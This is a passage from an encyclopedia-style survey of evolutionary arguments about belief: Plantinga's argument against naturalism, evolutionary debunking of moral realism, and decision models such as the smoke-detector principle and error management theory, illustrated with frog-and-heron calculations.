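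Plantinga holds that a brain state with the same neural properties but different content would have had the same effects. Boudry and Vlerick reply that this treats content as a label that could be attached to anything. If someone swaps the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys, the key now marked "4" still enters a 3, and the machine still adds correctly. Lemos quotes another answer from Plantinga's reply to the philosopher Evan Fales, that a belief can be about a tree and still be false, as when someone mistakes a beech for an elm. This answer works against theories that determine only which object a belief is about. It is less effective against Law, who links a belief's content to the action that would satisfy a desire if the belief were true.

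Law offers the link as a plausible suggestion, and concedes that Plantinga could revive the argument by showing that such links are unlikely if naturalism is true. In *Can Teleosemantics Deflect the EAAN?*, Leahy examines a related idea, Ruth Millikan's theory that the content of a mental state depends on its evolved function. Leahy finds Plantinga's reasons for dismissing the theory inadequate, but thinks it answers the argument only with an additional premise. Law's link is also weaker for beliefs that have little to do with action, and naturalism may be one of them.

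### From low probability to defeat

Law and Marques Segundo mainly dispute the claim about selection. Fitelson and Sober, Draper, and Boudry and Vlerick also dispute the inference from that claim to self-defeat. The philosopher William Talbott grants the low probability for the sake of argument and disputes only that inference.

Fitelson and Sober point out that improbable things happen. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full deck is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it need not doubt that the deck was full or that they saw the card correctly. Likewise, a naturalist could accept that reliable minds were an unlikely product of evolution and still have other grounds for thinking we have them. Plantinga answers that the naturalist would have to use the suspect faculties to assess those grounds. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to judge a man's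 honesty by his own word.

Much then depends on whether the naturalist has a defeater in the first place. Plantinga uses analogies to argue that the naturalist does. If you bought a thermometer and then learned that the factory's owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of the instruments unreliable, you would stop trusting it, even though you couldn't say how likely it was to work. In another example, from *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (Plantinga 2000), a space traveler finds a radio-like device on a distant planet. It produces English sentences about matters such as whether Caesar had eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. The traveler has no idea who made the device or why, and so should not believe the sentences.

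Draper thinks both examples ignore whether we had a good reason for trust to begin with. If you had a good reason to trust the thermometer, learning something uninformative about its origin would not take that reason away. Plantinga himself holds that everyone, including naturalists, starts with a rational belief in R. The examples seem persuasive in large part because the factory owner is a saboteur, which is positive evidence of unreliability, and because the traveler never had a good reason to trust the radio.

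Draper's reply works only if the probability that our cognitive faculties are reliable (R), given naturalism and evolution (N&E), is inscrutable. He agrees that a low probability would defeat R, but denies that anyone can show it to be low. He says that naturalists need not be materialists, and that nobody could have predicted from N&E alone whether the content of beliefs would affect behavior. Fitelson and Sober deny that R is defeated in either case, whether the probability is low or inscrutable.

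Talbott's reply uses an imaginary drug, XX, which Plantinga discusses at length in *It's No Illusion!*. XX ruins the cognitive faculties of 95% of those who take it, while a gene protects the other 5%. Twenty scientists take it, believing that just one of them has the gene. It seems to one of them, Helen, that the others are seeing pink elephants and have forgotten their chemistry, but her own memories and experiences still fit together. Talbott thinks this coherence gives her good reason to believe she has the gene. Plantinga disagrees. He argues that if we learned that Sam had taken XX and that everything seemed coherent to him, we would still put the chance that he was reliable at about 0.05, and that Helen should judge her own case in the same way.

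Whether the figure stays at 0.05 depends on how often ruined minds seem coherent to themselves. If they always do, Helen learns nothing from the fact that her own mind seems coherent to her. If only one in ten does, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is reliable from 5% to about 34%. Talbott also describes a man who learns that he was exposed to a similar poison and given the cure. Plantinga agrees that this man has no defeater, but says that the naturalist knows of no cure. A naturalist who thinks that selection favors true beliefs would dispute that, so the disagreement returns to step 1.

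Critics also question how far the doubt spreads. Fitelson and Sober note that a reason to doubt that 90% of our beliefs are true is not necessarily a reason to doubt that half of them are. Boudry and Vlerick argue that people can start with moderately reliable faculties and improve on them with instruments, mathematics and criticism from others. That process produced the theory of evolution, but not Paul's opinion of the tiger. Plantinga says that anyone who went to a laboratory to have their faculties checked would already be assuming that those faculties work. This is a good answer to someone who doubts everything, but not to someone who has only found that human judgment is better on some subjects than on others.

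Naturalism itself may be one of the harder subjects. Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, accepts that evolution could make beliefs reliable where people can check them against experience, but argues that naturalism is a metaphysical belief that nobody can check this way. This version of the argument avoids the charge of total skepticism, though it would count equally against a naturalist's confidence in other metaphysical views. By contrast, *The evolutionary argument against naturalism* (2022) treats trust in our faculties as a commitment that all reasoning presupposes and that lies outside rational evaluation.

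### Does theism do better?

Theism makes reliable minds likely if it includes the claim that God wanted creatures capable of knowledge. Fitelson and Sober observe that if God set evolution going and never intervened, reliable minds would be no more or less likely than under evolution alone. They also doubt that traditional theism predicts the uneven reliability and systematic biases of human judgment. A theist can reply that God had reasons to create limited minds, but Marques Segundo objects that adding such claims makes the hypothesis of guided evolution hard to test.

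In 1993 Plantinga also offered a "preliminary argument" that N&E is probably false because our faculties are in fact reliable. He assumed that R is almost certain, that R is improbable given N&E, and that theism and N&E have comparable probabilities before R is considered. Fitelson and Sober showed that these assumptions conflict if theism and N&E are the only serious options and start out about equally probable. For example, if each has a probability of 0.5, and R has a probability of 0.2 given N&E and 1 given theism, the overall probability of R is 0.6, which is far from certain. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga admits an error in the preliminary argument but says it doesn't affect the main one.

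Fitelson and Sober conclude that neither side can answer someone who doubts all human reasoning at once. A theist who trusts reason because God is not a deceiver has used reason to reach that conclusion, and Plantinga himself notes this circularity in Descartes. He claims only that theism gives believers no reason to start doubting. Boudry and Vlerick suggest that theism might give them a reason, since religious belief could be one of the useful falsehoods that evolution produces. But this worry concerns religious belief in particular, and a theist who thinks that God guided evolution need not accept it.

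Plantinga argues that a view defeats itself if it implies that its own source is unreliable. The same reasoning can be used against religious views, much as critics have used it against Donald Hoffman's theory of perception. Stacey and McNabb (2025), in *Sola Scriptura and the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, apply it to Protestants who accept *sola scriptura*, the doctrine that scripture is the supreme authority in matters of faith, and who also think the Catholic and Eastern churches have fallen into error. They argue that if so many Christians have gone wrong, any Protestant is unlikely to be able to judge disputed points of doctrine reliably, including *sola scriptura*.

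## Evolutionary arguments against moral beliefs and against perceptual beliefs

Plantinga's argument, if it works, counts against every belief of an evolved mind. Other philosophers argue that evolution gives us reason to distrust our moral beliefs, or a certain theory of what those beliefs are about, but not our beliefs about rocks and predators.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form that such arguments share:

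1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it would have led to the belief whether or not the claim was true.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that a bridge is safe. Once they realize this, they have a defeater for the belief, though the bridge may still be safe. But an irrelevant cause is not always a defeater. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more talented musician, but this is no reason to doubt the theory of relativity. An off-track process defeats a belief only if it leaves no room for evidence or good reasoning to explain the belief.

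### Joyce's argument

Richard Joyce argued against moral beliefs in this way in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) and *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Lecture notes from a Harvard course, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), trace the steps. Joyce starts with help among relatives, which selection favors when

r × B > C

Here B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, r is one half. Selection can spread a tendency to give up one child of your own so that your sister can raise three more, because half of three is more than one. Selection also favored helping people outside the family who would return the help, and being hostile toward those who didn't.

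Our ancestors knew nothing about genes, so they could not have helped each other in order to spread them. They might simply have wanted to help, but tiredness, distraction or a competing desire can easily override a want. Joyce thinks that selection instead disposed people to believe that they are required to help, whatever they happen to want. The argument then runs as follows:

1. We evolved to make moral judgments because making them improved our ancestors' fitness.
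2. Making them would have improved our ancestors' fitness even if they were not true.
3. So we would have evolved to make them even if they were not true.
4. So we evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So they are unjustified.

Without the second premise, the argument would count just as much against arithmetic, which presumably also helped our ancestors. To support the last step, Joyce imagines John, who is so paranoid that he would believe Sally was out to get him whatever she did. John's belief gives us no reason to think she is, but she still might be. Similarly, Joyce needs a separate argument to show that moral judgments are probably false.

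### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues against realism about values, not against the values themselves. Realism holds that some things are good, right, or worth doing independently of all our attitudes toward them.

Street first argues that selection has strongly influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a kindness is a reason to be kind in return. An ancestor who took kinship as a reason to harm someone would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection acted on inherited tendencies simpler than full moral judgments, such as a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its offspring calls for a response. These tendencies later influenced what people judged on reflection.

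Realists must then decide whether this influence had anything to do with the truth about value. If it did not, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might have arrived at the truth, but only by luck, so most of our values are probably wrong, a conclusion Street finds too far-fetched to accept. A realist could reply that reflection has corrected our values. But we can assess values only by appealing to other values, and Street argues that if selection distorted all the values we started with, the ones we use to make corrections are distorted too.

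Realists who see a connection between selection and truths about value usually claim that selection favored ancestors who could grasp those truths. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that, as a scientific hypothesis, it is worse than the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, values helped our ancestors because they linked circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants.

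Street argues that the adaptive link account is simpler, because it needs no independent truths about value, and clearer, because nobody has explained how grasping such truths would have helped anyone survive. She argues that it also explains more, including why people tend to favor their own group, a tendency many of them reject on reflection, and why people don't hold useless values, such as treating the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it.

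Street concludes that we should give up realism. If what is valuable ultimately depends on what we value, there were no independent truths about value for selection to miss. Joyce draws a different conclusion because, as Kahane explains, he thinks that when we make moral statements, we claim to describe requirements independent of our attitudes. If evolution gives us no reason to believe in such requirements, moral beliefs are unjustified, though Joyce thinks we may have practical reasons to go on talking as if they were true.

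### Predators and children

Street exempts beliefs about fires, cliffs and predators from the argument. A biologist explaining why it helped our ancestors to believe that a predator was near has to say that there were predators, and that they ate people who failed to notice them. But the biologist can explain why it helped to value one's children by saying only that people who valued their children looked after them. Joyce likewise finds that scientists writing about the moral sense do not assume that anything was really right or wrong in the ancestral environment.

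Values are also useful only when combined with accurate factual beliefs. As Street notes, a tendency to return favors benefits only someone who can tell who has done them a favor. The adaptive link account therefore presupposes that our ancestors were fairly good at detecting their circumstances, which gives Street a principled reason not to follow Plantinga into doubt about everything. But the account supports only as much accuracy as action required. Our ancestors had to tell lions from antelopes, though this alone does not show that a lion is much like our percept of it, and Donald Hoffman's theory of perception relies on the possibility that it is not.

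### Griffiths and Wilkins's test

Griffiths and Wilkins (2010) turned this contrast into a general test in *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?* and also applied it in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*. They ask whether the facts a kind of belief is about help explain why having such beliefs led to evolutionary success. They call an argument that makes this connection a "Milvian bridge", after the battle that Constantine won in 312, supposedly because his Christian beliefs were true.

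Everyday beliefs about physical objects pass the test. Wilkins and Griffiths think it is a mistake to say that selection favors fitness instead of truth, because accurate belief can be a means to fitness. For comparison, some frogs signal by waving a hind leg. Biologists can ask whether selection favored the signal because it is silent or because other frogs can detect it beside a noisy stream. It would make no sense to ask whether selection favored it for working beside streams or for increasing fitness, since working beside streams is how it increases fitness.

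They add that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, and that it is hard to see what an organ that uses so much oxygen could be for, if not tracking the truth. This is less convincing, because the brain could instead be for making Street's adaptive links. The better argument is that an animal needs information about its circumstances to fit its responses to them.

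Scientific beliefs withstand the evolutionary argument indirectly. Scientists use observation and inference to defend their methods, and these abilities helped our ancestors. Boudry and Vlerick used much the same reasoning against Plantinga.

Moral beliefs fail the test if moral realism is correct. Darwin wrote that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. According to Wilkins and Griffiths, current explanations of morality, like Darwin's, do not refer to any advantage in detecting objective moral facts. But some philosophers hold that a person who calls cruelty wrong is expressing commitment to a norm, not describing a fact. On that view, moral judgments have no facts to track, so the test does not apply.

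Religious beliefs also fail the test, and most believers would not accept the same way out, because they think their beliefs describe something real. Some researchers explain religion as a costly signal of loyalty or a source of group cohesion, and others as a by-product of an overactive tendency to see agents behind events. None of these explanations requires any god to exist. In *Did natural selection select for true religious beliefs?*, Van Eyghen and Bennett (2020) disagree about whether religious beliefs could still pass. Van Eyghen argues that if there is a spiritual environment, true religious beliefs would help people deal with it, much as true beliefs about other people help us get along with them. Bennett objects that dealing well with God might make a life holier, but the test also requires that it led to more descendants. Wilkins and Griffiths acknowledge that independent arguments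 for God's existence could still justify religious belief.

### Did selection cause our moral beliefs?

Critics also question the causal premise. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the particular evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. Kahane thinks the details matter little. If our basic moral tendencies spread by drift, for example, their origin was even more a matter of chance.

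That answer does not cover beliefs that people reached by reasoning. Kahane himself says that values vary too much within and between cultures for evolution to explain them all straightforwardly. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* raises a related objection: if people sometimes hold a moral belief because they have recognized a good reason for it, a purely causal explanation is incomplete, just as it would be for mathematical beliefs. Street's point about contaminated tools could answer this, but only if evolution has distorted nearly all our starting values.

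It is also hard to debunk only the moral beliefs one dislikes. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer distrust the intuition that it is wrong to push one person in front of a trolley to save five, because selection would have given us an aversion to close-up violence. They think this kind of argument does not undermine impartial concern for everyone. Kahane objects that selection also explains why we care about other people at all, and that extending a suspect concern for relatives and friends to strangers does not make it trustworthy.

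### Replies from a third factor

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, David Enoch defends realism with the idea that two things can be correlated without either causing the other if a third thing accounts for both. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors toward values that promoted survival. If survival is good, many of those values were correct, even though facts about goodness never caused anything.

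In a similar account, Erik Wielenberg proposes that certain mental capacities give a creature rights. Any creature that can believe it has rights must have those capacities, so its belief will be true. If Enoch or Wielenberg is right, Joyce's second premise is doubtful, because the facts that made a moral belief useful, or made it possible, also make it true.

Debunkers object that "survival is good" is itself the kind of belief whose justification is in question. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false. Either way, Skarsaune argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries that realists already had about moral knowledge. But this does not help anyone find out whether the claim is true. Darwin's bee-like people could also start from the premise that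 the good of the hive matters most, and conclude that selection had led them to the truth about killing their brothers.

Other realists try to restore a direct connection between moral facts and our evolved moral beliefs. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the tracking account fail. A realist might say, for instance, that moral facts are natural facts about what sustains cooperation, which our ancestors would have benefited from knowing. Street replies that we would still have to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and that we would rely on the same evolved values to do so.

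### What "would have been false" means

Joyce's second premise is about what would have happened if our moral judgments had not been true. Many philosophers think the most basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been false. If so, it is unclear what situation the premise describes.

Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, separates two things that a debunker might mean. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false. It is safe if we could not easily have had a false belief instead. On the standard interpretation, a belief in a necessary truth is automatically sensitive, because there is no possible case in which it is false. And if selection was bound to give us our basic moral beliefs, we could not easily have had different ones. For a basic moral truth p,

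P(p) = 1 and P(we believe p) ≈ 1, so P(p and we believe p) ≈ 1

If our moral beliefs are true, then the more firmly natural selection fixed them, the safer they are, meaning that they could not easily have been false. Debunkers could reply that we would hold the same beliefs even in the impossible case where basic moral truths were false. Clarke-Doane thinks that this would prove too much, because the same reasoning would count against our perceptual beliefs. If atoms arranged like a chair did not make up a chair, we would still believe that they did.

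Clarke-Doane also denies that arithmetic withstands evolutionary arguments better than morality does. Joyce holds that we cannot explain why it helped to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that it is true. A person who sees one lion to the left and one to the right, and concludes that there are none, will probably get eaten. Clarke-Doane answers that the relevant fact is about lions. If exactly one lion is on the left, exactly one is on the right, and no lion is in both places, there are exactly two. Logicians can state this without referring to numbers, so the explanation does not need any truths about numbers. Critics reply that a fact about lions cannot explain why the belief is useful in general. Clarke-Doane suggests more general principles that might, but admits that our knowledge of some of them may be as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic.

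Street objects that realists must believe in a massive coincidence, and debunkers can say that this undermines moral beliefs even if they are sensitive and safe. Clarke-Doane replies with a principle called Modal Security, according to which information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are sensitive and safe. Clarke-Doane says it is uncertain whether the principle is true, and some cases seem to count against it. Suppose a hypnotist gave you all your beliefs about which twelve-digit numbers are prime, picked the numbers for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, and would never have picked others. If the numbers are prime, your beliefs are sensitive and safe. But once you learn about the hypnotist, you should surely stop trusting those beliefs until you have checked them. If so, the lack of connection between the beliefs and the facts matters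 in itself, and debunkers do not have to say what would have happened if morality had been different.

### Does the defense of perception assume perception?

Biologists rely on perception when they infer from predators, bones and fossils that predators ate our ancestors. A moral realist can therefore accuse debunkers of a double standard for letting perception, but not moral judgment, support its own reliability. Street answers that we need not regard our starting stock of factual beliefs as mostly off track, because the tracking account is the best explanation of them. But that explanation also rests on factual beliefs, so it could not persuade someone who doubted all of them.

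A better answer is that using perception to check perception can reveal errors. Researchers can test whether an animal's behavior changes when a predator is added or removed. People can compare sight with touch, and both with instruments. These checks could have shown that percepts have no connection to the world, and they have revealed limits, such as our inability to see the ultraviolet colors that other animals see. By contrast, nobody can remove the goodness of survival to see whether people still believe that survival is good. But checking perception this way would miss an error that affected every sense and every instrument reading in the same way.

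The contrast between moral and perceptual beliefs thus depends on an explanatory link between truth and success, which nobody can establish for perception without some circularity. If we allow the circularity, perception is better supported, because it has passed tests that it could have failed. Moral realists therefore lack a comparable explanation of how they know moral truths, but this does not show that their moral beliefs are probably false. Street's claim that most of them would be false depends on the assumption that the truth about value could lie almost anywhere among the possible values. That assumption needs an argument, as does Plantinga's assumption that any given belief has an even chance of being true, and someone who has set aside all beliefs about value has no basis for estimating the odds.

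## Decision models of when true beliefs and when biased errors pay

Stich's rats illustrated how needless caution can benefit an animal. Biologists and psychologists have turned this reasoning into decision models, which specify how probable each state of the world is and how good or bad each response would be for the animal in that state. Such a model can show exactly when a rule that makes more mistakes leaves an animal better off, but it is much harder to tell from the model what the animal believes.

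### The smoke-detector principle

Suppose a frog hears a rustle that could be a heron or the wind. Diving costs the frog C, because it has to stop feeding. If it stays and there is a heron, it suffers a harm H. Assume that diving always prevents the attack. If p is the probability that the sound came from a heron, the expected loss from staying is p × H, so the frog should dive whenever

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

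Suppose a frog loses 200 (C) each time it dives and 20,000 (H) each time it stays put when a heron is there. It should then dive whenever the chance of a heron is above C/H, or 1%. Over 100 sounds that each have a 2% chance of coming from a heron, the frog would lose about 40,000 by always staying put and 20,000 by always diving. It should therefore dive every time, even though about 98 of the 100 dives will be false alarms.

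Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this reasoning to explain why panic, pain, coughing and vomiting so often occur when nothing is wrong. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast, because one that stayed silent during a fire would be far worse. In Nesse's example, fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the threshold for fleeing is again a 1% chance of a lion. For noises at that threshold, 99% of responses will be false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all responses, but the overall rate will be lower if the animal also hears many noises that are obviously lions.

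The threshold also depends on how well the defense works. If diving saves the frog from only half of all attacks, the threshold doubles to 2%.

### How noise, base rates and costs set the threshold

The frog cannot observe p directly. It hears a sound of a certain loudness, and both herons and wind can be loud or soft. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, gives the loudness at which the frog should start to respond. Combining Bayes' rule with the condition above, the frog should dive when

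P(sound | heron) / P(sound | wind) > [P(wind) / P(heron)] × [C / (H − C)]

The left side is how much more typical the sound is of herons than of wind. On the right, the first ratio is how much more often wind makes the sounds than herons do. The second is the loss from a false alarm divided by the extra loss from a miss, which is failing to respond to a threat that is present. The extra loss is H − C because the frog would still have lost C if it had dived.

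If herons make one sound in ten, the right side is 9 × 200/19,800, or 1/11. The frog should then dive even at a sound ten times as typical of wind as of herons.

To turn this into a loudness, suppose that wind sounds average 0 on some scale and heron sounds average 2, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold then depends on how common herons are:

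| Share of sounds made by herons | Dive if louder than | Herons detected | Wind sounds that cause a dive | Dives that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.3 | 99.95% | 90% | 47% |
| 10% | −0.2 | 98.6% | 58% | 84% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 44% | 1.6% | 97% |

As herons become rarer, the frog should dive less readily, yet a larger share of its dives will be false alarms. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* calls a threshold halfway between the two averages impartial, a lower one gullible and a higher one fastidious. By that standard, a frog in a pond where herons make 1% of the sounds should be impartial, even though 95% of its dives will be false alarms. Where herons make only 0.1% of the sounds, the frog should be fastidious and ignore more than half of the herons. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't show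 that an animal's threshold is biased toward caution, and the risk of severe harm doesn't always justify a low threshold.

Better hearing reduces both kinds of mistake. If heron sounds averaged 4 instead of 2, and one sound in ten came from a heron, the share of the frog's dives that were false alarms would fall from 84% to 42%. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, does a similar calculation for a danger that does 1,000 times as much harm as the defense. The same improvement lowers the share of false alarms from 89% to 65%, so they still outnumber the useful responses.

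Payoffs can also change from one moment to the next. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* starts with the standard assumption that each outcome has a fixed payoff, then lets payoffs change as an animal's energy reserves run down. If a starving frog loses 2,000 by diving, and one sound in ten comes from a heron, the frog's best threshold rises from −0.2 to 1.0. An observer who did not know the frog was hungry might think it had become more confident that there was no heron.

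Nesse found no measurements of how signal and noise are distributed for the body's defenses. He reasons that the two must usually be separable, because our defenses are not constantly triggered, but says that widespread anxiety could suggest they overlap considerably for some dangers. He infers both from the behavior the model is meant to explain. Without separate measurements of the cues, the base rate of danger and the fitness losses involved, almost any rate of false alarms could be optimal for some values of these quantities.

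### Biased action or biased belief?

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied this kind of reasoning to human judgment in what they called error management theory. Seixas and Al-Shawaf write in *Error Management Theory and the Evolution of Cognitive Bias* that the theory requires one type of mistake to have consistently reduced fitness more than the other over evolutionary time. Haselton and Buss proposed, for instance, that men overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed chance to mate reduced ancestral men's reproductive success more than a rejection did.

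The claim that men overestimate women's sexual interest is about what men believe, but the calculation behind it is about what they should do. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) illustrates the difference with the actor George Clooney. Suppose a missed opportunity would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he should approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested, and he knows this, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. He will look overconfident even though his beliefs are accurate.

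In general, let z be the cost of the worse mistake divided by the cost of the milder one. Someone who always picks the option with the higher expected payoff will act to avoid the worse mistake whenever its probability exceeds

1 / (1 + z)

When the two mistakes are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%. It falls to 25% when one is three times as harmful as the other, and to 1% when it is 99 times as harmful, as for the frog. Much of the drop comes from the first small differences in harm, so even a mild difference can greatly change how someone with accurate beliefs behaves.

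McKay and Efferson think part of the confusion comes from how Haselton and the psychologist Daniel Nettle defined adopting a belief, as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, a frog that dives when the chance of a heron is 2% has adopted the belief that there is a heron. But the frog could dive for the same reason that people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. McKay and Efferson say that if error management theory is only about behavior, it reduces to a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty.

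These models also show that behavior reveals little about its causes. A person might avoid the costlier mistake because they overestimate the chance of danger, overestimate how bad it would be, or too readily assume they are in a situation where one mistake is worse. Countless combinations of these biases would produce the same choices. One bias could even push toward the costlier mistake if the others compensated.

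A biased belief can also do harm. Suppose a sound has a 0.2% chance of coming from a heron but the frog puts the chance at 2%. If it applies the correct 1% threshold, it dives, losing 200 to avoid an expected loss of 40. It has allowed for the danger twice, once in its estimate and again in its decision rule. Suppose instead that the frog has a cruder rule and dives only when it thinks a heron is more likely than not. A large overestimate would then help, because without it the frog would ignore a 40% risk of attack. Whether a biased belief helps therefore depends on the rule that turns beliefs into actions.

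McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theory must also assume that something prevents organisms from having the beliefs that follow from Bayes' rule. For example, expecting an approaching object too early is better than expecting it too late, but it is better still to estimate its arrival correctly and prepare in good time. The early estimate is an advantage only if the accurate one is unavailable or takes too many resources. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) also hold that cognitive biases can be optimal, and suggest that explaining them might require analyzing how the limits of the mechanisms behind behavior evolved.

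Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, list several such limits. An animal may be unable to track how often it makes mistakes and how much they harm it, since it may never notice them, let alone their later effects on its fitness. Even with that information, the calculation would be difficult and prone to error. A biased belief might also use fewer resources, work faster or evolve more easily than an accurate one. Finally, natural selection may not reach a better system if every path to it passes through intermediate forms that are less fit than the current one.

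These limits explain how selection could favor a biased belief, but most of them would equally favor a biased reflex. A frog that dives at every shadow also saves time and computation, without having to believe anything about herons. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko deliberately made no assumptions about psychology in their model of superstitious behavior, which Johnson and colleagues describe, so their result applies to bacteria as well as people.

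Showing that a belief is biased therefore requires a test in which accurate and biased beliefs would lead to different choices, such as one where both mistakes are equally harmful. Even then, the bias may have a source other than natural selection. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, consider social learning and present incentives, as well as evolved biases, as reasons people hold unjustified beliefs.

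### Catching every case or avoiding false beliefs

In the simplest model of belief, accuracy always wins. Roche and Sober consider organisms that judge a single proposition, which is true with probability p. Believing it when it is true brings a benefit b₁, and disbelieving it when it is false brings b₂. If the organism makes mistakes at rate e₁ when the proposition is true and e₂ when it is false, its expected benefit is

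p × b₁ × (1 − e₁) + (1 − p) × b₂ × (1 − e₂)

Lowering either error rate raises the total, so the best possible organism makes no mistakes. But when an organism's senses are limited, lowering one rate often raises the other, as it does when the frog changes its threshold.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called the two sides of this trade-off Cartesian and Jamesian reliability, and Nanay (2023) adopts these names in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*. Cartesian reliability is the head-to-world reliability described earlier, or how often the frog is right when it believes there is a heron, and Jamesian reliability is the world-to-head kind, or how often the frog believes there is a heron when there is one. The names refer to Descartes, who wanted above all to avoid error, and William James, who thought that excessive fear of error makes us miss truths.

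Suppose that one sound in ten comes from a heron, and that a frog dives exactly when it believes there is a heron. A jumpy frog, with a threshold of −0.2, detects 98.6% of herons, but only 16% of its heron beliefs are true. A calm frog, with a threshold of 2, detects half of the herons, and 71% of its heron beliefs are true. The jumpy frog judges 48% of all sounds correctly, and the calm frog 93%. But the jumpy frog loses about 152 per sound on average, and the calm frog about 1,014.

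Other environments favor the opposite policy. Nanay points out that when food is plentiful but mixed with poisonous lookalikes, an animal does well to believe that something is food only on good evidence. When food is scarce and nearly everything that looks edible is edible, it does better to avoid missing any food. The same animal may need good evidence to believe that something is food but little evidence to believe that a predator is near. Since neither kind of reliability, avoiding false positives or avoiding misses, is best everywhere, Nanay concludes that selection does not favor reliable beliefs in general.

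Daniel Dennett replied to Stich that arriving at false beliefs is advantageous only in rare circumstances. Nanay doubts that such circumstances are rare, because in many environments food is scarce and mistakes do little harm. Neither has counted the cases, and no model could provide the count. Researchers in many fields arrived at the logic of error management, though few of them cited each other, and Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that the logic is robust. This is good evidence that the logic is sound, but all of these models assume that some mistakes do more harm than others, so their agreement does not show how large the difference usually is in nature.

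Winning in a model also shows only that a strategy beats the rivals the modeler included. Roche and Sober show that their bolder frog, which tries to tell flies from pellets, can beat the cautious one that eats both, even if the bolder frog is nearly always wrong. In one case, pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating a pellet subtracts 80 from a frog's payoff, while eating a fly adds only 2. If the bolder frog mistakes 90% of flies for pellets and 90% of pellets for flies, it still does better than the cautious one because it avoids a tenth of the pellets. But both frogs lose heavily, and a third frog that ate nothing would beat them.

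### One belief, several decisions

In the models so far, each belief affects only one decision, but a frog's belief that there is a snake in the reeds could affect where it feeds, hides and lays its eggs. The philosopher Christopher Stephens, who named Stich's objection "better safe than sorry", modeled beliefs and desires separately in a 2001 paper, so that a single belief could combine with different desires. He concluded that selection favors reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, though not all.

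An example with invented figures shows why the number of decisions matters. Suppose there is a snake in the reeds 20% of the time, and a frog that meets it loses 100 points. If there is no snake, the frog gains 5 points by finding insects in the reeds. When a heron attacks, the frog can hide in the reeds or in open water, where it loses 40 points on average. It can lay its eggs in the reeds or lose 30 points by traveling to another pond. One frog always believes there is a snake, another always believes there is none, and a third knows the chance is 20%. Each does what seems best given its belief.

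| Decision | Believes "snake" | Believes "no snake" | Knows the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to feed in the reeds | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| Where to hide from a heron | −40 | −20 | −20 |
| Where to lay eggs | −30 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | −70 | −56 | −40 |

The belief that there is a snake is false four times out of five. It still leads to the better choice about feeding, because it keeps the frog away from a small reward that carries a serious risk. In the other two decisions, the frog gives up more to avoid the reeds than the danger justifies, and over all three it does worse than the frog that believes there is no snake.

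The result depends on how often each decision comes up. If the frogs choose where to feed twice for every time they hide or lay eggs, the total for "no snake" falls to −72, and the false belief again does better. The frog that knows the chance of a snake does better than both in either case, because it can avoid the reeds when little is at stake and use them when the alternative is worse. This is the strongest argument for accuracy in these models, but it favors accurate probabilities, which are harder to acquire and use than a flat belief. If the frog can only believe "snake" or "no snake", whether the true belief does better depends on which decisions the frog faces.

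*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* allows a cognitive system's value to be summed over many tasks, but sets aside the trade-offs that arise when different tasks use the same system.

### Representations that guide movement

Nanay thinks selection does favor accuracy in one kind of mental state. To eat an apple, an animal must represent where the apple is, how large it is relative to the animal's grip, and how much force it will take to lift. Nanay calls these pragmatic representations. They are probably unconscious and may be unlike beliefs. An animal that gets them wrong cannot eat, mate or escape in any environment.

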